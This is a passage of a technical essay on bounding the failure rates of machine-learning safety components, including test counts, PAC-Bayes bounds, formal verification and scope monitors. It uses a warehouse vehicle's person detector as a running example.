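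Morikawa and Matsubara rate the development workload of this kind of quantitative evaluation at 1 on a rough scale from 0 to 3. That may be fair for class A, but it is probably too low for class E, at least if testers count failures. In their own example, they avoid counting by assuming that the errors of a model that estimates distance follow a normal distribution, whose spread can be estimated from a few thousand measurements. Class E then requires the tolerated error to be at least about 5.6 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 5 cm, the rest of the system has to tolerate errors of 28 cm in either direction.

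This replaces 120 million trials with an assumption about very rare errors. In 12,000 measurements from a normal distribution, testers should expect about one error beyond four standard deviations and none near 5.6, so they cannot use the test to check the assumption for errors that large. If the model occasionally measures the distance to a shelf behind the person, the error may be several metres, however small the usual spread is. The method cannot be used for a detector that either finds a person or doesn't, because there is no spread to measure.

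### Adding prior knowledge

Testers can also use a Bayesian analysis to combine the counts with what they knew beforehand. They start with a probability distribution for the miss rate, called the prior, and update it with the test results. A neutral prior, under which all miss rates are equally likely, has almost no effect here. It is equivalent to adding one encounter without a miss, so the 300 crouching people count as 301.

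A more optimistic prior can be equivalent to many more encounters. But if the makers had 12,000 encounters without a miss and wanted to claim class E, their prior would have to be equivalent to nearly all of the 120 million. The test would contribute only 0.01% of the evidence, so an assessor would mainly be judging the prior.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) illustrate the risk of relying on a strong argument made before testing. In their example, people are 90% confident in an argument that a new type of aircraft has a mishap on at most one flight in a million. If the argument is wrong, the probability of a mishap is unknown and might be 1. The overall risk on the first flight could therefore be as high as 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 1, or slightly more than 10%.

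Experience without accidents quickly reduces this number, because a very unsafe aircraft would soon have an accident. Suppose the makers of the detector are 90% confident that it misses at most 0.05% of crouching people, but have no idea what the miss rate is if they are wrong. Before the test, the chance that it misses the next crouching person could be about 10%. After 300 encounters without a miss, the chance is at most 0.063%, however they distribute the remaining 10% of their belief among higher miss rates. If they had started with 50% confidence, the maximum would be 0.14%.

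These percentages are much lower than the 0.99% from the zero-failure formula, partly because they are average chances for the next encounter rather than limits at 95% confidence. They also depend on the initial 90%, which the makers would have to justify. Good results from an earlier version of the detector might support it, but the makers' general optimism would not.

### Harder tests and several detectors

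The makers could concentrate testing on encounters that they expect to be difficult, such as those in the dimmest permitted light with a quarter of the person hidden. Suppose such encounters make up 1% of those in the scope and account for all the misses. Testing 3,000 of them without a miss would then bound the miss rate at 0.1% among difficult encounters and 0.001% overall. That would meet the SIL 1 target with a hundredth of the encounters otherwise needed.

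But the makers would have to know that the detector never misses anyone in the other 99%. If they know only that it does no worse in easy encounters than in difficult ones, the overall limit is 0.1%, the same as from an ordinary test of 3,000 encounters. The stress test would still have the advantage that this limit would not depend on the mix of easy and difficult encounters. However, people may misjudge what a model finds difficult, as with the detector that identified street art as a bus.

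Redundancy could reduce the number of tests needed even more. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest using three or more components that different teams design and train on different data, or that work from different kinds of input. If three detectors fail independently, the probability that all three miss is the product of their miss rates. Each would then need a miss rate of at most 0.29% for the three together to reach class E. About 1,000 encounters without a miss would support that rate for one detector.

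The smaller number of trials is enough only if the detectors fail independently. If one person in 10,000 is so well hidden that all three detectors miss them, the combined miss rate is at least 0.01%, which is 4,000 times the class E limit. Such a shared weakness is plausible, since hidden legs considerably raised the average miss rate of the eight pedestrian detectors tested on pictures from European cities. The makers would again need 120 million trials to measure how often all three fail together. There is better reason to expect independent failures from different sensors, such as a camera and a laser scanner, but an obstacle such as a solid pallet can block both.

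### A lower claim for the detector

A more realistic option is to lower the requirements on the detector. Morikawa and Matsubara describe a separate monitoring mechanism that detects dangerous situations and brings the system to a safe state. If this mechanism is sufficiently independent, developers build it to the full SIL, and the trained component no longer counts as safety-related. The component then needs no guaranteed accuracy, though an unreliable one would make the vehicle stop very often.

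The makers could also divide the task between the detector and a laser scanner. At one encounter per hour, a miss rate of 0.099% means just under one miss per 1,000 hours. If the scanner stops the vehicle in at least 99% of the encounters in which the detector misses the person, there is less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. This barely meets the SIL 1 limit and leaves almost no allowance for failures of the controller and brakes. The people the detector misses may also be harder for the scanner to find. To support the 99% figure without assuming that the detector and scanner fail independently, the makers would need about 300 encounters in which the detector missed someone and the scanner stopped the vehicle. They have six inside the scope, so they would have to create the rest deliberately.

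Strigini (2025) draws a similar lesson from older debates in aviation. In the 1980s, Bev Littlewood questioned the claim that Airbus fly-by-wire control had only a 10⁻⁹ probability of catastrophic failure per flight. According to Strigini, writing out the probabilistic argument for a claim can show that the claim is outlandish. Engineers may still be able to prove a more modest version, usually after finding further evidence that the written argument shows they need. According to Herd and colleagues, current safety cases combine quantitative arguments for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest, and complete statistical evidence for a whole system is typically neither available nor required.

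### A proposed certificate for neural networks

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to make such limits a condition of approval. They criticise the EU AI Act and other AI frameworks for requiring safety without defining an acceptable failure rate or a way to verify it. Their proposal has two stages:

1. A competent authority sets the acceptable failure probability, which they call δ, and the range of disturbances that the component has to withstand, such as sensor noise or glare.
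2. The developer uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability. The component passes if the limit is no higher than the authority's value.

(In the formulas above, δ was the chance that a limit is wrong. Here it is the permitted failure rate.)

In the second stage, gRoMA randomly selects pictures that the model classifies correctly from one category, such as "pedestrian detected". RoMA adds random disturbances to each picture and records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, rescales them if necessary, and calculates the probability that a disturbance causes an error. gRoMA then averages the probabilities and adds a margin for sampling error, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any quantity between 0 and 1.

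With two stages, the developer can't choose a target after seeing the result, and an independent body can repeat the test without access to the model's internals. If the values are not normally distributed, the developer has to narrow the range of disturbances or check every possible input. IEC TS 62998-1 already sets fixed numerical targets for protective sensors, so the idea is less new in machine safety than in AI law.

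The evidence for the method comes from earlier experiments, which Levy and Perl summarise. On networks of about 300 neurons for aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA's results were within 1% of exact calculations. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test with typing errors in text, the values did not follow a normal distribution, but the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact result.

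That is good precision for comparing models but much too coarse for the targets Levy and Perl have in mind. Their case study is an emergency braking system for cars, with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. An error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large. Levy and Perl divide the permitted risk among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise according to how often each occurs, and they describe the test procedure. They report no sample size or measured failure rate, and they leave full empirical validation to future work.

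Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality lets developers calculate the required sample size in advance, but that its bounds are notoriously conservative. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it requires ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, while the zero-failure formula would require 4.6 billion trials. In the warehouse test, Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper bound of about 1.2% on the miss rate inside the scope, compared with 0.099% from the exact method. The target is also a rate per hour, while gRoMA calculates a probability per disturbed picture, so someone would have to convert one into the other, as the L/D formula does for demands.

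The certificate also covers less than the phrase "true failure rate" in the paper's abstract suggests. Because gRoMA starts from pictures that the model classifies correctly, it leaves out people the model misses in the original picture. For the warehouse detector, the certificate would bound how often glare or noise hides a person the detector would otherwise find. The makers would have to add this bound to the ordinary miss rate, for which they still need a test count. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and situations outside the agreed range, and they warn that random sampling can overlook a narrow set of disturbances with catastrophic results.

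### Doubts about the evidence behind the count

An exact binomial bound accounts only for sampling error, not for a poor test set or a measure that has little to do with safety. In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe that it is often unclear how a performance measure relates to a safety requirement, how developers should choose its target value, and how confidently anyone can reason about safety from the result. Their method uses Subjective Logic, a probability calculus that divides judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, to express each piece of evidence as an opinion and then combine the opinions.

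A companion paper works through the numbers. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, trained a network to recognise German traffic signs. It found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. The corresponding opinion is

belief = 470/482, disbelief = 10/482, uncertainty = 2/482,

where the extra 2 in each denominator has the same role as in CUBICS. For a cautious estimate, Herd and Burton take the lower end of what they call a 95% interval, 95.6%. That interval appears to be a 99% one, since their formula gives a lower end of about 96.2% at 95%. The exact binomial bound for the same counts, which allows for error in one direction only, is 96.5%.

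They then reduce their trust in the result because the network's confidence scores are slightly inaccurate. This moves belief and disbelief into uncertainty and lowers the cautious estimate to 94%. If the test data covers only 90% of the scope, the lower end falls to 70%.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments (2026)* describes a similar adjustment for a model that detects traffic cones. The model found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. With so many cones, sampling error is small, and the exact bound would be about 94.9%. The developers still add uncertainty because they do not know enough about the data set's quality.

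These adjustments highlight weaknesses that a count omits, but the adjusted figures are not statistical guarantees. A limit at 95% confidence has a known error rate if its assumptions hold. Nobody has shown how often the true recall would be below an adjusted figure such as 94% or 70%, and Herd and Burton call for empirical work on how well their distributions capture the uncertainty. The makers of the warehouse detector could publish the 99.90% with its assumptions and discuss the quality of the data separately, because a buyer would find it hard to tell which part of a single discounted number came from counting. Manufacturers also seem reluctant to adopt such methods. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments (2026)* attributes this mainly to the extra effort and a lack of guidance.

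### Dependent encounters

The exact bound treats the 12,000 encounters as independent. Suppose they involved only 40 workers, with 300 encounters each. If results for the same worker have a correlation of 0.01, a standard approximation divides the number of encounters by 1 + 299 × 0.01, or about 4. The evidence is then equivalent to roughly 3,000 independent encounters with 1.5 misses, and the guaranteed accuracy falls from 99.90% to about 99.82%.

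The effect can be much larger in a small slice. Suppose the 300 encounters with crouching people involved only 15 workers, and the detector always finds some workers and always misses others because of their clothes. The makers would then have 15 independent cases instead of 300 and could guarantee only about 82% accuracy. They can limit this problem by recruiting more people for the test and by treating all encounters with the same worker as a group when they calculate the bound.

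Dependence weakens the guarantee but does not make it worthless. The makers can estimate the correlation from their own data if it contains enough misses. With no misses, as in the crouching slice, they have to assume a value and should choose a cautious one.

### Missing labels

Errors in the labels are harder to correct because a larger test doesn't remove them. If the labellers overlooked one crouching person whom the detector also missed, the true result would be 1 miss in 301 encounters, and the guaranteed accuracy for the slice would fall from 99.0% to 98.4%. If they overlooked six people across the bounded scope whom the detector also missed, the average bound would fall from 99.90% to 99.84%.

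The stated confidence level does not cover this possibility, so the makers need separate evidence about the labels. They could record some encounters with a second sensor, such as a thermal camera, and count the people the labellers overlooked. That count also has a sampling error, which the final bound would have to include. At class E, a single overlooked miss in 120 million trials would invalidate the claim of a failure-free test.

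### Retrained versions

A bound from a test applies only to the tested version. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, developers cannot analyse the effects of retraining in enough detail to test only the affected parts, so they have to validate the whole system again. Retraining also makes it difficult to classify a model as proven in use, since that requires a long operating record for an unchanged version.

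Levy and Perl also require a new certificate after every material update or change in operating conditions. They consider this practical because their procedure is automatic, and they describe a cycle in which developers retrain and retest a model that fails. But repeated testing raises the chance that an inadequate model passes by luck. If every version is slightly too inaccurate and each test has a 5% chance of passing such a version, the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is about 51%, even if the developers collect fresh data for each test.

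To keep the overall chance at 5%, the makers of the warehouse vehicle could divide it among the versions they plan to test, as they did among the slices. With ten versions, each would have a δ of 0.5%, and a guarantee of 99.9% would require about 5,300 encounters without a miss instead of 3,000. They would also need new encounters for each version.

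## Mathematical bounds and formal proofs

Repeating the test for every retrained version is laborious, but there are two other kinds of guarantee, both mathematical. A generalisation bound covers every model that training could have produced, so it still holds after the developers have chosen one. A formal proof covers every input in a region. Both are hard to obtain for a network large enough to recognise people.

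### The price of choosing a model

Developers cannot apply the exact binomial bound to their training data, because training selects a model that does well on those particular examples. A network can memorise 100,000 labelled pictures, make no errors on them and still fail on new ones. A held-out test avoids this problem by using pictures that had no influence on the choice. A generalisation bound uses the training pictures and adds an allowance for the choice. Kaindl and Kramer give its typical form:

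true error ≤ training error + f(H, D, δ),

where H is the set of models that training could produce, D is the training data and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is false. Like a test bound, it assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same mix of situations as in use.

The simplest version is for a finite H, and its derivation resembles the Bonferroni correction for the 20 slices. For one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality states that the true error exceeds the error on n examples by more than ε with a probability of at most exp(−2nε²). With |H| models, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most |H| · exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

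true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A network with one million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With 100,000 examples and a δ of 5%, the added term is √(22.2 million / 200,000), or about 10.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous and would hold even for a network that gets everything wrong.

If the developers had fixed a single model in advance, ln|H| would be zero and the term would be 0.004, so nearly all of the 10.5 comes from choosing among the models in H. They would need about 110 billion examples to reduce the term from 10.5 to 0.01. With the original 100,000 examples, they could reduce it to 0.1 only for a network with about 90 weights.

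### PAC-Bayes and compression

The finite-class bound charges for every possible setting of the weights, including those that training would never reach. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") charge for how far training moved the weights from a starting assumption. Developers choose a probability distribution P over the weights before they see the data, and a second distribution Q around the trained weights afterwards. One common version is

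true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that Stefani and colleagues used to compare the proportions in a data set with their target. If the network still works when its weights are slightly wrong, Q can be wide and overlap more with P, which makes the divergence smaller. With 100,000 examples, a divergence of 2,000 gives a term of about 0.1.

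However, both errors in this formula are averages over networks drawn at random from Q. The guarantee therefore applies to a network that uses slightly different weights for each prediction, while a manufacturer would normally install one with fixed weights.

Compression bounds replace ln|H| with the number of bits needed to describe the trained network, multiplied by ln 2. If developers can round or remove weights until 3,000 bits are enough to describe the network, the term is again about 0.1. The bound then applies to the compressed network, which may be less accurate than the original.

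The table shows some of the lowest published bounds, all for standard research data sets. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 consist of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Most of the figures come from *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also compiles earlier results by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) and Bazinet and colleagues (2026). The other MNIST result is from *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026), which gives 947% as the classical PAC-Bayes bound for the same network.

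| Data set | Source | Network | Error on test pictures | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Random weights around the trained ones | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| MNIST | Göring and colleagues | ResNet-18, fixed weights | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| MNIST | *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* | Convolutional, 4.2 million weights | 0.8% | 8.8% |
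| CIFAR-10 | Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet-18, fixed weights | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, fixed weights | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, fixed weights | 19.4% | 44.6% |

Researchers can also include the bound in the training objective, so that training improves the certificate. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) develops a method for this. The paper describes its CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks, but Göring and colleagues list a bound of 58.2% from 2022.

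### A bound that resembles a test

Göring and colleagues got their results by ignoring the weights. They divide the training pictures into five parts and train five extra networks, each without one of the parts. For each extra network, they build a simple classifier that compares pictures by the values in the network's last hidden layer and assigns a new picture to the most common class among its nearest neighbours. They then measure three rates on pictures that the extra network did not learn from:

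1. how often the simple classifier is wrong,
2. how often it disagrees with the extra network,
3. how often the extra network disagrees with the final one.

The final network can be wrong only if at least one of these three things happens, so its error rate is at most the sum of their rates. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, or 8.7% in total. Allowing for sampling error in each rate raises the bound to 12.4%.

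The third rate requires new pictures, and Göring and colleagues used the 10,000 standard test pictures without their labels. If the labels are available, an ordinary test gives a much better result. The same network got 4.3% of these pictures wrong, so the exact binomial limit on its error rate is about 4.7%. The method is therefore mainly useful when new pictures are plentiful but labelling them is expensive. It also helps diagnose a network, since a high second rate indicates a different problem from a high third rate.

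Even the 2.3% bound for handwritten digits is 23 times the 0.099% limit that the warehouse detector's makers obtained by counting misses inside the bounded scope.

### Which measures predict performance on new data

A bound that is far too high can still help developers choose between networks if those with lower bounds also make fewer errors on new data. Jiang and colleagues tested this in a large experimental comparison, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020). According to Kaindl and Kramer's summary, many measures based on the size of the weights, or on how clearly a network separates the classes, failed to predict which networks would generalise well. The best predictors were measures of sharpness, which describe how easily small changes to the weights make the network worse. The most informative of these scale each change to the size of the weight.

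A measure may predict good performance without being connected to its cause. To test for a causal link, Göring and colleagues trained networks to read house numbers with an added penalty that pushed apart the internal representations of pictures from the same class. Accuracy on the training pictures stayed near 100%, but accuracy on new pictures fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. This suggests that keeping representations of the same class close together helps a network generalise, at least in the six-layer networks they tested.

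### From an error bound to a hazard rate

Kaindl and Kramer want safety engineers to use generalisation bounds in their hazard analysis. Developers would train a model, estimate its error rate in controlled experiments and calculate a bound. If the bound was too high, they would add training data, especially difficult cases, and repeat the process. Once it was low enough, they would combine it with the probability that the computer running the model fails. They would then use the result to calculate the rate of each hazard for the whole system, which must stay below a tolerable limit.

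For the warehouse vehicle with one encounter per hour, a bound of 12.4% on the miss rate would allow a missed person every 8 hours, and a bound of 2.3% would allow one every 43 hours. The limit from the test would allow one about every 1,000 hours, and even that falls far short of SIL 1. In 2020, Kaindl and Kramer thought that practically useful bounds were about to emerge. Bounds have become much tighter since then, but a test count is still the better input. The proposal works with a limit from any source, so the makers could use it with their existing test result.

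Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that the loop violates an assumption behind the bound, because when developers add difficult cases, the training data no longer has the same mix of situations as ordinary use. They call their procedure a heuristic use of statistics but still consider it more reliable than measured errors alone. This claim is doubtful if the measured errors come from a proper held-out test, whose assumptions are easier to check.

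Kaindl and Kramer also suggest treating a model like a hardware component, whose failure rate depends on temperature. A model could have one error rate for a Californian highway and another for an old Italian city. The warehouse would then need separate hazard calculations inside and outside the bounded scope.

### MLEAP: bounds for aviation models

Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out EASA's MLEAP project, which tested generalisation bounds among other methods, from 2022 to 2024. Its final report is the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). The project had three use cases:

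- **Speech recognition for air traffic control.** The target was to get no more than 10% of words wrong, whatever the speaker's accent.
- **Visual inspection of aircraft.** The system looks for dents and lightning damage, with a target accuracy of 95%.
- **Collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu).** Small neural networks replace large tables that contain a command for each situation.

The consortium first tried published bounds on six networks that classify small pictures of clothing. Each bound is an upper limit on the gap between a network's average loss on the training data and its average loss over the full domain. The loss is 0 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 100%, and 2.3 if it gives all ten classes the same probability. The measured gap was at most 0.4, but the bounds calculated after training ranged from 1.2 to 147.

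The consortium then designed a smaller network with 424,810 weights. This improved the guarantee by lowering one of the bounds from 14.4 to 0.8, but accuracy fell from 91% to 89%. Even with a bound of 0.8, the network might give the correct class an average probability of only about 37%.

Adding more data did not reliably help either. When the consortium added slightly rotated and shifted copies to the 60,000 original pictures, the error on the test set was lowest at about 100,000 pictures in total and then rose again. The consortium attributes the rise to the training data no longer representing the test data, the same difficulty as in Kaindl and Kramer's loop.

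For the aviation models, the results depended heavily on size.

| Use case | Weights in the network | Bounds on the gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 310 million | 7 to 16,425 |
| Visual inspection | 7 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Collision avoidance (each of 45 networks) | 13,000 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

The consortium estimates that tight bounds for the two larger models would need more than a billion training examples. Each collision-avoidance network had over 13 million examples, or about 1,000 per weight. At that ratio, even the simple finite-class formula gives a term of about 0.11, assuming 32-bit weights.

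Collision avoidance is also the case where engineers least need a bound, because the table is finite and they can compare the network's output with every entry. Only situations between the entries remain uncertain. The bound also doesn't limit how often the network chooses the wrong command. The network estimates a cost for each of five commands and selects the command with the lowest cost. The consortium points out that two costs may differ by only 1%, so a small error can change the choice.

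For large networks, the consortium recommends several kinds of evidence: statistical comparisons of models, simulations of different operating conditions, performance measures that match the industrial purpose, and conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. It also recommends analysing the remaining errors (5% or 1%) so that experts can decide whether they are acceptable. Where uncertainty remains, developers should make conservative assumptions, as aircraft certification already requires.

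This is sensible advice for finding weaknesses. The makers of the warehouse vehicle could learn a lot from studying each of their six in-scope misses. But most of these activities do not produce an upper limit on the miss rate, so they cannot replace the test count in a hazard calculation.

### How a verifier proves a property

MLEAP also examined whether a model's output stays stable when its input changes. The consortium compared statistical, formal and empirical methods and recommended combining them. Formal methods can give the strongest results, but usually only for a small part of the input space.

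The property researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. They take one picture that the network classifies correctly and choose a distance ε. The verifier must then prove that the classification stays the same for every picture in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. There are far too many such pictures to test individually.

A tiny network shows how a proof works. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are the brightness of two parts of the picture. It calculates

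h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5),
s = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.2,

and reports a person if s is positive. For a picture with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, s is 0.7, so the network reports a person.

If both inputs vary by up to 0.1, x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. Then h₁ is at least 0.2 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so s is at least 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.1. This proves that the network reports a person for every picture in the region.

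With a permitted change of 0.15, the same method gives a minimum of −0.2 for s, which proves nothing. The true minimum is still 0.1. The method underestimates it because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, although no single picture produces both. Other methods in the same family, called abstract interpretation, reduce this error by using more precise shapes than simple ranges, but they need more computation.

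An exact verifier instead describes every neuron as a mathematical constraint and uses a solver to search the region for a picture for which s is zero or negative. Any such picture is a counterexample that the developers can inspect, and if none exists, the property is proved. The search can be slow because each max(0, …) has two cases, and the solver may have to consider both. With 50 neurons whose case is undecided, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion.

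### The size of network within reach

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that approximate verifiers could handle networks with up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, more than exact solvers could. State-of-the-art networks in real systems had at least several million. Other methods offered weaker guarantees for larger networks, for example by sampling changes to the input to estimate how often they cause errors.

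Developers of neural-network verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in the sixth, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the goal as an objective comparison of scalability and speed, so the organisers run all the tools on standard hardware.

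The tools have probably progressed since 2023, though in 2025 the National Academies still considered large, deep networks beyond what they could verify. According to Bensalem and colleagues, some methods are limited by the number of neurons and others by how many inputs may change at once. A proof for a large network when only a few pixels may change is therefore not comparable to one for a small network when all of them may change.

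### Local robustness and correctness across the scope

Even a verifier that could handle a network of any size would not prove that the warehouse detector finds people throughout its usage scope. Suppose the makers take one picture from each of the 12,000 in-scope test encounters, and the detector finds the person in 11,994 of the pictures. For 10,800 of those 11,994, a verifier proves that the detector still finds the person if each pixel changes by up to 1% of its range. For the other 1,194, the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

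The detector's certified accuracy, the share of pictures for which it is both correct and provably stable, is then 90%. This is a valid lower limit on its accuracy under the worst changes of that size, but only for these 12,000 pictures. For new pictures from the same scope, the makers again need a statistical bound, about 89.5% at 95% confidence, because the proofs remove uncertainty about small changes to known pictures but not about which pictures will arise.

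Another limitation is that local stability does not entail good performance, as the MLEAP Consortium notes. A verifier might prove that the detector's output stays the same under small changes to a picture of one of the six missed people. The detector would then miss that person in every slightly altered version too.

Most variation in a warehouse is also much larger than the changes a robustness proof covers. If a worker in a dark jacket takes half a step to the side, the pixels along the edge of the jacket switch between dark and light, which is a change of far more than 1% of their range. A new posture or a pallet in front of the legs changes even more pixels. Proofs about small changes are most relevant to sensor noise and to deliberate attacks that alter a picture slightly.

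Engineers can sometimes prove a property for a much larger region if the inputs have a clear meaning. Each collision-avoidance network in MLEAP receives five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. An engineer could require that the network never advise doing nothing when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The engineer can define this region with ranges for the five numbers, and a verifier may be able to check all of it. Ranges of pixel values cannot define the set of pictures that show crouching people in the same way.

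### A statistical guarantee for a monitored network

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a deterministic guarantee, meaning no failures at all, is infeasible in practice. Engineers of conventional safety software can sometimes argue that a program may be perfect because it has a clear specification. This argument does not work for neural networks because their failures are too easy to find.

Some errors would remain even with ideal training. Bensalem and colleagues divide a network's error into three parts: error from imperfect weights, error from the limits of the chosen network design, and the Bayes error, which comes from ambiguity in the data and is unavoidable for any classifier. For example, if two people disagree about whether a dark shape behind a pallet is a person, training cannot settle which of them is right.

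They therefore aim for a statistical guarantee of the form

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

which resembles the average bound from a test. They think that a network can achieve it only in combination with a runtime monitor, a program that checks each input and rejects those on which the network may be wrong. Their proposed monitor works as follows:

1. Developers record the values inside the network for many inputs with known answers.
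2. They group similar records and enclose each group in a box, which they mark as good or bad depending on whether the network's answers were correct.
3. In operation, the monitor accepts an output if the new values fall in a good box and rejects it if they fall in a bad one.
4. The developers calculate a statistical limit on the error rate in each box and a second limit on how often new inputs fall outside the confirmed boxes.

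The guarantee would combine the two limits, but Bensalem and colleagues leave that derivation to future work and report no experiment. The approach also needs about as many test cases as any other method that counts errors. To show at 97.5% confidence that the error rate among accepted outputs is at most 0.05%, developers need about 7,400 accepted cases without an error, none of which were used to determine the boxes.

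A monitor that rejected every output would make the network perfectly safe but useless. For the warehouse vehicle, the critical output is "no person", so the monitor would have to check pictures of empty aisles. If the camera took ten pictures per second and the monitor rejected 5% of them, the vehicle would get a rejection every two seconds on average. It could not stop each time, so the makers would have to reduce the rejection rate or require several rejections in a row before stopping, and then test the new rule.

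Bensalem and colleagues also consider how a guarantee for one component contributes to a guarantee for the whole system. A guarantee that holds on average over all inputs is enough if the component's failures are unrelated to those of other components. If the failures are related, the analysis needs a guarantee for each input. The warehouse vehicle would need a guarantee for each input, since the same pallet can block both its camera and a laser scanner.

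## Runtime checks that the component is inside its scope

The makers of the warehouse vehicle can guarantee an accuracy of 99.90% inside the bounded scope, but 40% of the vehicle's encounters with people happen outside it. In those encounters, the guarantee is useful only if the vehicle detects that it has left the scope and responds safely, for instance by slowing down. A scope monitor is a runtime check that identifies such departures. It also makes errors, which the makers have to include in their calculation.

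### A bound on the total error

Assume that an alarm from the monitor always makes the vehicle respond safely and in time. A dangerous error then requires the detector to miss a person while the monitor raises no alarm. This can happen in two ways:

- The encounter is inside the scope and the detector misses the person. The probability is at most u, the upper limit on the miss rate inside the scope.
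- The encounter is outside the scope, the monitor does not detect this, and the detector misses the person. The probability is at most q, the share of all encounters that are outside the scope and undetected.

Adding the two gives

dangerous error rate ≤ u + q.

The makers' test count gives a u of about 0.10%. With 40% of encounters outside the scope, the total depends heavily on the monitor.

| Departures the monitor catches | q | u + q |
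|---|---|---|
| 99.75% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 99% | 0.40% | 0.50% |
| 95% | 2.00% | 2.10% |
| None | 40% | 40.10% |

The bound assumes the worst case, in which every undetected departure from the scope results in a missed person. In the test, the detector missed only 0.675% of people outside the scope. The makers cannot simply multiply q by this rate, because people may be hardest to detect in the same departures that the monitor fails to detect.

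From the test of all 20,000 encounters, the makers could already claim a miss rate of at most 0.37% without any monitor. Because the u + q bound is pessimistic, it is lower than this only if the monitor catches more than about 99.3% of departures. However, the 0.37% is valid only while conditions outside the scope resemble those in the test. If a new skylight dazzles the camera in the loading bay, the detector might miss far more people there. The u + q bound would still hold if the monitor caught these departures as reliably as the others.

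The bound also changes with the share of encounters outside the scope, which can be written as s. If m is the share of departures that the monitor misses, a slightly sharper version is

dangerous error rate ≤ (1 − s) · u + s · m.

For the monitor that catches 99.75%, this gives 0.6 · 0.10% + 0.4 · 0.25% = 0.16%. The result is a weighted average of u and m, so it cannot exceed 0.25% even if the vehicle spends all its time outside the scope.

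The makers need evidence for q as well as for u. They could replay the recordings of all 20,000 encounters and count those that were outside the scope but caused no alarm. To have 95% confidence in the total, they would calculate each limit at 97.5% confidence, which raises u to 0.109%. If the count were 11, the limit on q would be 0.098% and the total would be 0.21%.

They would also have to measure false alarms, since a monitor that always raises an alarm has a q of zero. The alarm also has to come early enough. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* addresses this with a framework for learning monitors that predict, from a sequence of observations, whether a system is about to leave its ODD.

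### Flight tests of a scope monitor

Some limits of a scope are easy to monitor because a separate sensor can measure them. A light meter could check that the warehouse is lit to at least 150 lux, and a wheel sensor could check the vehicle's speed.

Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, tested this kind of monitor on a drone. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* that monitoring the ODD can support both performance and safety. A longer follow-up, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), describes the design and gives figures for flights in October 2022.

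The drone stood in for an air taxi that must not land if there are people on the landing pad. A neural network searched pictures from a downward-facing camera for people, played by mannequins. The ODD had four conditions:

- a height of 20 to 50 m above the ground,
- a speed of up to 10 m/s,
- a camera angle within 10° of vertical,
- a position inside one of four overlapping areas of the airfield.

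The monitor checked these conditions with the drone's navigation sensors and a terrain map. A second monitor examined the picture. A switch marked the network's output as trustworthy only if neither monitor detected a problem.

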